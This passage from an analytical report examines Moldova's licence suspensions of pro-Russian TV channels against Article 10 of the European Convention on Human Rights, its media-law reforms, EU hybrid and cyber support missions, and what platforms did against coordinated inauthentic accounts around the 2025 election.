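The suspensions led Orhei TV and Accent TV to close, but TV6 and Canal 5 continued online, and Publika TV kept its news website and, for a time, its social media accounts. Programmes from Primul în Moldova reappeared on GRT, the public broadcaster of Gagauzia. In July 2023 parliament took away GRT's place on the national multiplex, only months after the regulator had granted it for nine years. Shor's Moldova24 was online from the start.

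It is much less clear whether viewers followed the channels online. These accounts track channels rather than audiences, and a station that moves to the internet may keep most of its viewers or almost none. *CSO Meter 2025* (Gîscă, 2026) found that the internet was the main channel for disinformation throughout 2025. This could be because the suspensions pushed disinformation online or, more simply, because Russian operations were moving to TikTok and Telegram anyway, as they have in countries that closed no channels. The suspensions probably made Russian-made television less convenient to watch, especially for older people, but nobody has shown that they reduced belief in what it broadcast.

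### The argument over Article 10

The government justifies the measures first by pointing to the war. "We are daily subject to attacks on the part of the Russian Federation," Recean said when announcing the second round. President Sandu defended the first round as a way to stop fugitives from endangering the state in order to escape justice. Cristian Jardan, the culture minister, told Media Azi in late 2025 that the Investment Council's power had "a certain logic" because the state needs to know who funds the media and why. He also admitted that the power could lead to abuse and suggested reserving it for extreme situations.

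Ownership is a better reason than content for suspending a station's licence. A fine for one misleading bulletin does little about a channel that a sanctioned businessman runs as a political tool, because he can pay it. Officials can also check who owns a station without deciding what is true, but they must show who the owner is and what the danger is.

Media organisations mostly object to the lack of such proof. After the October 2023 suspensions, they accepted that the state needed to act but said the Commission had given no "serious, compelling, argument-based and duly proven reasons", as IPN's *Media NGOs concerned over non-transparent suspension of licenses* reports. The Venice Commission's 2022 opinion is sometimes relevant here, but only by analogy, because it dealt with the regulator's staged sanctions and came two months before the first suspensions.

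Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the freedom of broadcasters to publish and of audiences to hear them. A state may restrict that freedom if it acts under a clear law, pursues a legitimate aim such as national security, and goes no further than a democratic society needs. The broadcaster must also have access to a court that can correct mistakes.

The aim of the suspensions is the easiest part for the government to defend. The Independent Journalism Center, one of the government's most persistent critics, accepts that the threat is real and that the security concern "may have been substantial".

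The legality of the suspensions is harder to establish, particularly for those ordered by the Investment Council. The law appeared in the official gazette on 23 December 2023 and the council applied it four days later, so no broadcaster could have adapted to it. Moldova's Constitutional Court had also ruled in December 2012 that it was unconstitutional to suspend or withdraw a licence with immediate effect before a court had considered the case. That ruling concerned the regulator and an older law, so it doesn't automatically invalidate the council's power. But its reasoning applies at least as well to the council because the council, unlike the regulator, is part of the government.

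On necessity, the Commission never explained why fines or a seven-day suspension would not have been enough, and it gave no evidence specific to each channel. The courts then refused to pause the suspensions while reviewing them.

Defenders of the suspensions can cite *NIT v. Moldova*, in which the Strasbourg court's Grand Chamber ruled in April 2022 that Moldova could close a television channel, but most of the differences between the cases weaken the government's position. A judgment of Moldova's Supreme Court of Justice records that the broadcasting regulator itself withdrew NIT's licence in April 2012, after monitoring its news bulletins. The regulator had already imposed lighter sanctions for numerous serious breaches of the rules on pluralism, and NIT could contest the findings in court. In 2022 and 2023, a political body ordered the suspensions, most channels in the second group had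 no relevant record of penalties, and the orders contained few facts to contest.

Two differences help the government. NIT lost its licence permanently and in peacetime, whereas the emergency suspensions were formally temporary and came while a neighbouring country was under invasion. Strasbourg judges might well allow a state more discretion in such conditions. That argument would be strongest for the December 2022 suspensions and weakest for TVC21, because the government did not claim that the station's output posed a threat.

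These measures are not a general crackdown on the press. Reporters Without Borders ranked Moldova 31st of 180 countries in its 2026 press freedom index, up from 35th in 2025. The evidence mostly supports a narrower objection, that the government had good reasons to act against some of these channels but did not prove its case against each one.

### Reforms up to late 2026

Through Law 33/2025, Parliament removed the most criticised power, the Investment Council's express right to suspend or withdraw broadcasting licences, with effect from 20 April 2025. The Council can still fine companies over unapproved investments and order them to reverse a deal. If they refuse and irreparable harm is imminent, it can temporarily suspend their economic activity. For a television company, such a suspension could have the same effect as losing its licence.

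The European Commission published its *Republic of Moldova 2025 Report* (2025) in November, more than six months after the change. According to the Independent Journalism Center, the Commission still called on Moldova to review licence withdrawal under the investment law and align it with EU and international standards, because Moldova had only partly carried out the Commission's earlier recommendations. In its next report, in November 2026, the Commission praised the pace of reform but warned that passing laws is not enough unless the authorities apply them effectively, according to PRO TV Chișinău's *Republica Moldova a făcut progrese în drumul spre UE* (2026).

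Law 221/2025, in force since 21 August 2025, made the Audiovisual Council more independent. Parliament can no longer dismiss the whole council by rejecting its annual report, a power it had given itself in 2021. Members serve six-year terms and lose their seats only on grounds listed in the law. This is an improvement, but the council played the smallest part in the suspensions, so the change will matter most if future governments leave such decisions to it.

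In mid-2025 parliament also debated fines for people and organisations that spread disinformation online, according to the European Policy Centre's *It is Moldova's moment* (2025). It is unclear whether the proposal went further. Parliament adopted rules for video-sharing platforms that year, along with safeguards for editorial staff against searches, seizures and interception.

The new mass media law, draft 123/2026, replaces a press law from 1994. It passed its first reading on 11 June 2026 with 53 votes. Балахнова (2026), in *Парламент одобрил в первом чтении закон о СМИ*, reports opposition fears that a media register run by the culture ministry would become a political lever. Parliament passed the law in second reading on 24 August. Vlas (2026), in *Noua lege privind mass-media, votată în a doua lectură*, explains that outlets can operate without registering, but only registered outlets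 can receive state subsidies. This puts pressure to register on small newsrooms that depend on public money. The law takes effect six months after publication, so not before late February 2027.

On 29 October 2026 parliament also adopted changes to the audiovisual code, which take effect after a similar delay. They increase the share of Romanian-language programmes and include measures meant to secure GRT's independence. The version that passed first reading in August also widened the Audiovisual Council's powers, according to Jurnal TV's *Cota serviciilor de televiziune în limba oficială* (2026). PAS presented the changes as protection against propaganda, but a language quota is poorly targeted for that purpose because it applies equally to honest and dishonest programmes in Russian.

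The intelligence service's powers have been expanding while the Investment Council's have been shrinking. Law 100/2025 broadened the legal concept of extremism and the measures available against media that spread extremist material. In May 2026 the Venice Commission found several of the law's key terms too open-ended and warned that the intelligence service's role before any court ruling could discourage legitimate speech. A further proposal, still under consultation in July 2026, would let the service decide which online material is terrorist and order its removal, generally within one hour. The service would have to identify the exact page and give reasons, which is more detail than the public received about the websites blocked in 2025. The Independent Journalism Center wants parliament to add independent authorisation or rapid, automatic confirmation by a judge.

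## European Union teams and cooperation with online platforms

Moldova's authorities could take a television channel off the air, but they were short of cyber defence expertise and had no legal power over TikTok or Facebook. The EU has sent specialists to Moldova since 2023, and in 2025 it held a joint exercise in Chișinău with the largest platforms.

### The EU Partnership Mission

EUPM Moldova is a civilian mission under the Common Security and Defence Policy, the framework for the EU's operations abroad. The EU established it on 24 April 2023 at Moldova's request and launched it on 22 May. Some accounts date the launch to 31 May, when Josep Borrell, then the EU's foreign policy chief, attended the opening ceremony. According to *Targeted Support in action* (2024), published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), the mission was the first of its kind to focus on hybrid threats.

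The mission is non-executive, so its staff advise Moldovan officials and can't investigate anyone or order anything removed. According to EUPM Moldova's *Aim of the Mission*, they help draft strategies against hybrid threats and foreign information manipulation, and identify what the security services need in order to detect attacks and trace who is behind them. A small project cell turns some of this advice into practical support. The mission has up to 72 permanent staff, about five times as many as the StratCom Centre had at the end of 2025, though the mission's staff also cover crisis management and cybersecurity.

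On 20 May 2025 the Council of the EU extended the mission's mandate to 31 May 2027. It asked for more strategic advice and told the project cell to focus on projects that follow from that advice. The budget for the two years is €19.8 million, according to Agence Europe's *EU extends its partnership mission in Moldova* (2025). *How the EU Rewrote its Cyber Diplomacy Playbook in Moldova's 2025 Elections* (Pup, 2026) describes almost the same sum as an increase on the earlier budget, which seems to be a misreading. Neither the mission's website nor its anniversary factsheet gives the budget for the first two years, so they don't show how much the funding grew.

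In that factsheet, from May 2026, EUPM Moldova (2026) reports that it has:

- helped train more than 6,600 Moldovans and prepared 105 people to train others
- carried out 112 activities to build skills and organised 21 study visits to EU countries
- donated equipment and software worth more than €5.3 million, and supported donations worth over €4.5 million from three member states

These activities show that the mission has been busy, and busier recently, since it had counted just over 62 skills activities by May 2025. They don't show whether training has helped any official spot an operation sooner. The mission also reported about 8,000 hours of work by short-term experts in its first two years. That equals between four and five years of full-time work by one person, which is modest for a programme that covers so many institutions.

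The new institutions are closer to being results of the mission's work. The mission supported the creation of the Cybersecurity Agency, the National Crisis Management Centre and the StratCom Centre, as well as laws on crisis management and critical infrastructure. But Moldova's parliament and government took those decisions, and nobody can say how different the institutions would be without the mission. EUPM Moldova (2025) says the mission also helped design the StratCom Centre's methods for detecting and analysing disinformation campaigns. The mission's mandate specifically mentions early warning, but this was still only a concept in the Centre's plan for 2026.

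### Twelve days in spring 2025

A Hybrid Rapid Response Team provides help for a much shorter period. The EU's 2022 defence strategy called for such teams, and the Council approved a framework for them in May 2024. According to the Council of the EU's *Hybrid threats* (2024), they draw on national and EU experts, both civilian and military, chosen to suit the threat. Member states, partner countries and EU missions already in the field can receive a team, but only on request.

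Moldova's deputy prime minister and foreign minister asked for an EU team to help counter hybrid threats in a letter that the Council registered on 10 March 2025, according to the Austrian Parliament's EU document catalogue entry, *Letter from the Deputy Prime Minister and Minister of Foreign Affairs* (2025). The Council's working party on hybrid threats had the letter on its agenda the next day. A mission concept was ready for approval by 25 March, and the team worked in Moldova from 28 April to 9 May.

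The team arrived seven weeks after it was requested, which is slow for a rapid response. The delay mattered little because the election was still five months away. But the team left 20 weeks before the vote, so it could help the authorities prepare but was gone before the September attacks.

The *Final report of the EU Hybrid Rapid Response Team* (2025) is dated 5 June, and the *Lessons-learned report from the deployment of a Hybrid Rapid Response Team* (2025) is dated 20 June. The Austrian catalogue lists the titles and dates of both reports, the letter and the mission concept, but does not include the texts. The letter is marked "LIMITE", which restricts a Council document to internal circulation. Outsiders can therefore establish when the team arrived and left, but not how many experts it had, what they recommended or whether Moldova followed their advice. Some secrecy is reasonable, since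 Russia could use a list of a country's weaknesses, but a short public summary would still have been possible.

The EU does not appear to have sent a second team to Moldova. In September 2025 the Council began reviewing the teams' operating rules, and a discussion paper the next month proposed a pilot scheme with EUPM Moldova for short deployments of hybrid and cyber experts. Agence Europe's *EU to deploy a rapid response team to deal with hybrid threats* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the EU announced a team for Armenia, ahead of the country's election on 7 June.

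### Two kinds of cyber help

Cyber Rapid Response Teams have a similar name but protect computer systems. They belong to a group of member states that cooperate through PESCO, a framework for joint defence projects. At the request of Moldova's state cybersecurity service, experts from eight of these states went to Chișinău for the October 2024 presidential election and referendum, according to the Lithuanian Ministry of National Defence. They looked for weaknesses in government services, partly by trying to break into them, and monitored the systems during the vote. It was the group's largest mission to Moldova.

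The EU Cybersecurity Reserve is an emergency service for large cyber incidents, set up in 2025 under the EU's Cyber Solidarity Act. Moldova gained access by joining the cybersecurity part of the EU's Digital Europe funding programme, and the Council authorised the reserve's use for Moldova in July 2025. Pup reports that the EU deployed the reserve for the first time anywhere before Moldova's September election. Pup also describes this as the first time the EU had sent cyber experts abroad to help a candidate country, which is true only of the EU's own schemes, because the member states' team had been in Chișinău a year earlier.

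On election day the authorities still had to block a whole hosting platform to deal with a cyberattack. This may mean that preparation failed, or that the prepared response kept the damage away from the election systems. Pup does not describe the reserve's work in enough detail to tell.

### What leverage Moldova has over platforms

The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires large platforms to assess and reduce risks to elections, but only within the EU. According to Just Security's *How Tech Platforms Allowed Russia Into Moldova*, Moldova's own rules apply only to platforms with a legal presence in the country, and Meta, Google and TikTok have none. Moldova can therefore fine a small broadcaster for unbalanced coverage, but these companies decide under their own guidelines how to handle a false post with hundreds of thousands of views.

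Moldova has to rely on persuading platforms to cooperate. The Central Electoral Commission agreed a partnership with TikTok, which opened a page of official election information in its app on 21 August 2025. Users visited the page more than 88,000 times. Google and Meta promised to cooperate actively with the commission. These arrangements are useful, but a company that breaks its promises faces no penalty in Moldova.

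Moldovan authorities can also report material to the companies. Meta and Google blocked most of what the StratCom Centre reported in late 2025, but reporting works only after somebody has noticed the material. On election day, more than 150 inauthentic accounts and pieces of content were flagged on Facebook, according to the StratCom Centre's *Tactici, tehnici și proceduri de manipulare folosite de Rusia* (2025). Among them were 26 paid advertisements that drew at least 1.3 million interactions within a few hours. Advertising should be the easiest content to check in advance, because advertisers have to go through the platform's own system and pay.

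EU countries can sometimes press platforms on Moldova's behalf. On 4 September 2025 Romania's audiovisual regulator used the DSA to warn TikTok about coordinated accounts that could influence Moldovans voting in Romania, according to Radio Moldova's *TikTok accused of "inauthentic behaviour" influencing Moldovan voters in Romania*. The warning concerned only voters in Romania, but such complaints could have a wider effect, because more than 275,000 Moldovans voted abroad in 2025, many of them in the EU, and an account that TikTok deletes after a Romanian complaint also disappears in Moldova.

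International IDEA's *Mapping election-related FIMI enablers and incentives* recommends legally requiring Meta, Google, TikTok and Telegram to cooperate with Moldovan authorities, ideally under rules tied to the EU's Digital Services Act. Because Moldova is not an EU member, it would have to enforce these rules alone, against companies for which it is a tiny market.

### The stress test of June 2025

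On 11 June 2025, the European Commission and the Moldovan authorities held a one-day crisis simulation in Chișinău. Representatives of Meta, Google and TikTok took part alongside state institutions, fact-checkers, journalists, civil society groups and cybersecurity teams. The scenarios covered disinformation, cyberattacks, platform manipulation and AI-generated content that imitates a real source, according to the European Policy Centre.

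The European Policy Centre calls the exercise the first of its kind. It was probably the first in Moldova, but Kroet (2025) reported that Romania's communications regulator had invited TikTok, Meta, Google and X to a similar test that March. Platforms have legal duties under the DSA in Romania, but those that joined the exercise in Moldova did so voluntarily. X and Telegram are not on the published list of participants in Chișinău.

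The organisers announced the aim of the exercise and who took part, but published accounts contain no findings, such as how long a platform took to answer an urgent request or whether anyone fixed a weakness the exercise exposed. Martin-Rozumiłowicz and Kužel, two election specialists, argue in *Moldova Story* that exercises before the vote gave officials clearer procedures and faster decisions. This is plausible, but they don't compare response times before and after the exercises.

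Veridica's *FAKE NEWS* describes a disinformation article that presented the simulation as preparation by the EU to rig the election. Publishing a summary of the findings might have made that claim slightly less believable.

### What platforms removed and what researchers still found

TikTok has published the most detailed figures. *How we protected the safety of our community during Moldova's parliamentary elections* (2025) reports that the company broke up five networks with at least 7,593 accounts in August and September. They promoted pro-Russian politicians and tried to discredit the government. When the post was published on 21 October, TikTok said it had disrupted eight covert operations against Moldova that year, including these five.

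Between 1 July and election day TikTok also removed more than 134,000 fake accounts, 1,173 accounts that impersonated Moldovan public officials, and more than 9,300 posts that broke its rules on elections, misinformation or AI content. It found 91 per cent of those posts before anyone reported them. The figure for fake accounts is probably the least informative, because TikTok does not say how many of them had anything to do with politics.

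Meta and Google do not seem to have published comparable figures for the 2025 vote. Before the 2024 election, Meta removed a network built around roughly a dozen invented Russian-language news brands, as Cybersecurity Help's *Meta removes disinformation network targeting voters in Moldova ahead of election* reports. Researchers traced more than 100 Facebook pages to Shor's network that year, and the pages' advertisements apparently earned Meta more than $200,000. Just Security says that when Meta removed some of the advertisements, near copies soon appeared under new names.

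A great deal was still online as the 2025 vote approached. The paid network that DFRLab investigated remained active days before it. Voinea and Ioniță, in *Analysis of coordinated inauthentic behavior in Moldova*, the election observers of Promo-LEX and the StratCom Centre each found other accounts that posed as ordinary users:

| Who looked | Period | Method | What they found |
|---|---|---|---|
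| Voinea and Ioniță | 30 days, published 23 days before the vote | Followed 469 hashtags on TikTok, 87 of them political, and examined some 3,400 videos and 36,338 comments | 100 inauthentic accounts |
| Promo-LEX | Three days of the campaign | Looked for accounts that promoted nearly identical content | About 500 accounts; some videos passed a million views |
| StratCom Centre | May to September 2025 | Monitored several platforms with its own staff | 1,347 inauthentic accounts on TikTok and 155 on X |

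Comparing these counts with TikTok's doesn't show what share of the accounts it removed. The studies may have found some of the same accounts, and TikTok's post gives only totals, so researchers can't check whether a reported account was among the 7,593. TikTok found far more accounts than anyone else, presumably because it has technical data that outsiders can't see.

The number of accounts is also a poor guide to how many people saw their posts. In the StratCom Centre's sample, 8 per cent of the TikTok accounts, or about 108, had some two million followers combined and drew more than 42 million interactions. Removing those 108 early would have done more good than removing thousands of accounts with no audience.

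Blocked users often came back. The Independent Journalism Center's *End of election campaign on TikTok* reports that several accounts disappeared around election day and that clones then posted the same messages. Popular influencers also returned quickly, and after the vote they switched to claiming that the result was false. *A Data Driven Analysis* (Martinescu and Dima, 2026) uses data from seven kinds of source, including Telegram, TikTok, Facebook and the Russian network VKontakte, but collection stopped on 23 September, so the data can't show how well the platforms coped in the last five days before the vote.

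The StratCom Centre found that Google's and Apple's platforms had also distributed apps for Shor's online television services. According to Martinescu's *A Vote at the Fault Line of Europe* (2026), reporters at the Moldovan outlet Deschide.md found that two Russian operatives had spent more than €500,000 promoting the Moldova Mare party on Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and Google Ads. Moldpres' *No political advertising on TikTok* reports that TikTok does not accept political advertising, so if the reporters are right, at least part of this spending must have got around its rules.

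### Telegram, and what changed in 2026

Telegram is the largest gap in this cooperation. The organisers of the paid network gave instructions there, and Martin-Rozumiłowicz and Kužel describe hundreds of Telegram groups that worked as command centres for vote buying and mobilisation. Yet Telegram did not join the June exercise, and the electoral commission's published partnerships were with other companies. TikTok can delete accounts created by members of a Telegram group, but the organisers can then use the same group to tell them to open new ones.

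The pattern continued after the election. DFRLab's *TikTok accounts use AI-generated videos to incite anti-government protests in Moldova* (2026) identified at least 25 TikTok accounts that appeared to coordinate AI-generated videos against PAS and President Sandu. The accounts called for protests on 25 March 2026, which did not take place. This isn't clear evidence of how much influence the network had, because Moldovan police were also watching it.

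Officials have shifted their focus towards the people who fund such networks. In July 2026 the StratCom Centre's *Răspunsul statului Republica Moldova la amenințările hibride* (2026) argued that content moderation is necessary but not enough, because disinformation depends on couriers, recruiters and money that no platform can remove. The clone accounts support this argument, although it also suits a state that has much more power over couriers than over platforms. In June the EU had imposed sanctions on six people for destabilising Moldova, including Anton Tregub, one of the two operatives in the Moldova Mare case.

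### Who gets the credit for 2025

Olivier Onidi, a deputy director-general at the European Commission, called the election's success "a shared achievement" of Moldovan courage and EU support, according to the Moldovan Ministry of Internal Affairs. Independent analysts mostly agree that outside help mattered but disagree about what mattered most. Pup gives the EU a central role and sees the election as a turning point in the EU's ability to defend a partner as American support declined. Martin-Rozumiłowicz and Kužel give more weight to cooperation inside Moldova, where the electoral commission received weekly campaign finance reports, prosecutors and financial investigators worked together to trace suspicious money, and groups such as Promo-LEX gave early warnings. They count foreign partners as one part of this effort.

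Pup's evidence is good on what the EU sent and when, but it can't show that this support caused an attack to fail. The case for cooperation inside Moldova is somewhat stronger, since it rests on things that officials did differently from 2024. It also fits Shor's shift from cash towards cryptocurrency as controls on money tightened, though that shift also shows how quickly the organisers adapted. Martinescu concludes that convictions, sanctions and party bans had "degraded but not dismantled" Shor's network by 2025, and that it moved online and into other parties.

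Platforms get much less praise. Just Security calls for local-language moderators who can act within hours and disclosure of who paid for each political advertisement, not just "after-the-fact press releases". TikTok's figures partly rebut the charge that it did nothing, but they don't resolve the complaint about delay. Its announcement came more than three weeks after the vote and doesn't give the length of time the 7,593 accounts had been active.

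Dependence on outside money is another worry. When the Trump administration halted funding from USAID, the American aid agency, Moldova lost several unfinished cybersecurity projects, including one to protect critical infrastructure, and citizens' groups that monitor elections lost money. The International Telecommunication Union's 2024 cybersecurity index put Moldova in a lower tier than Georgia. EUPM Moldova's current mandate ends in May 2027, before the next presidential and parliamentary elections. Martin-Rozumiłowicz and Kužel warn that Moldova still has to turn "ad hoc resilience" into permanent arrangements.

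The election result doesn't show how much measures such as the hybrid team and TikTok's removals achieved, because party exclusions, mass police searches and a large diaspora vote may also have affected it. Martinescu argues that the operations aimed less to convert voters than to make them tired and cynical enough to stay at home. If so, turnout would be a better test than seats, although people stay at home for many other reasons.

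TikTok's summary of the election does not include how many people had seen a fake account's posts before the platform removed it, or how long removal took after the first report. Outsiders would learn more from these two simpler measurements.
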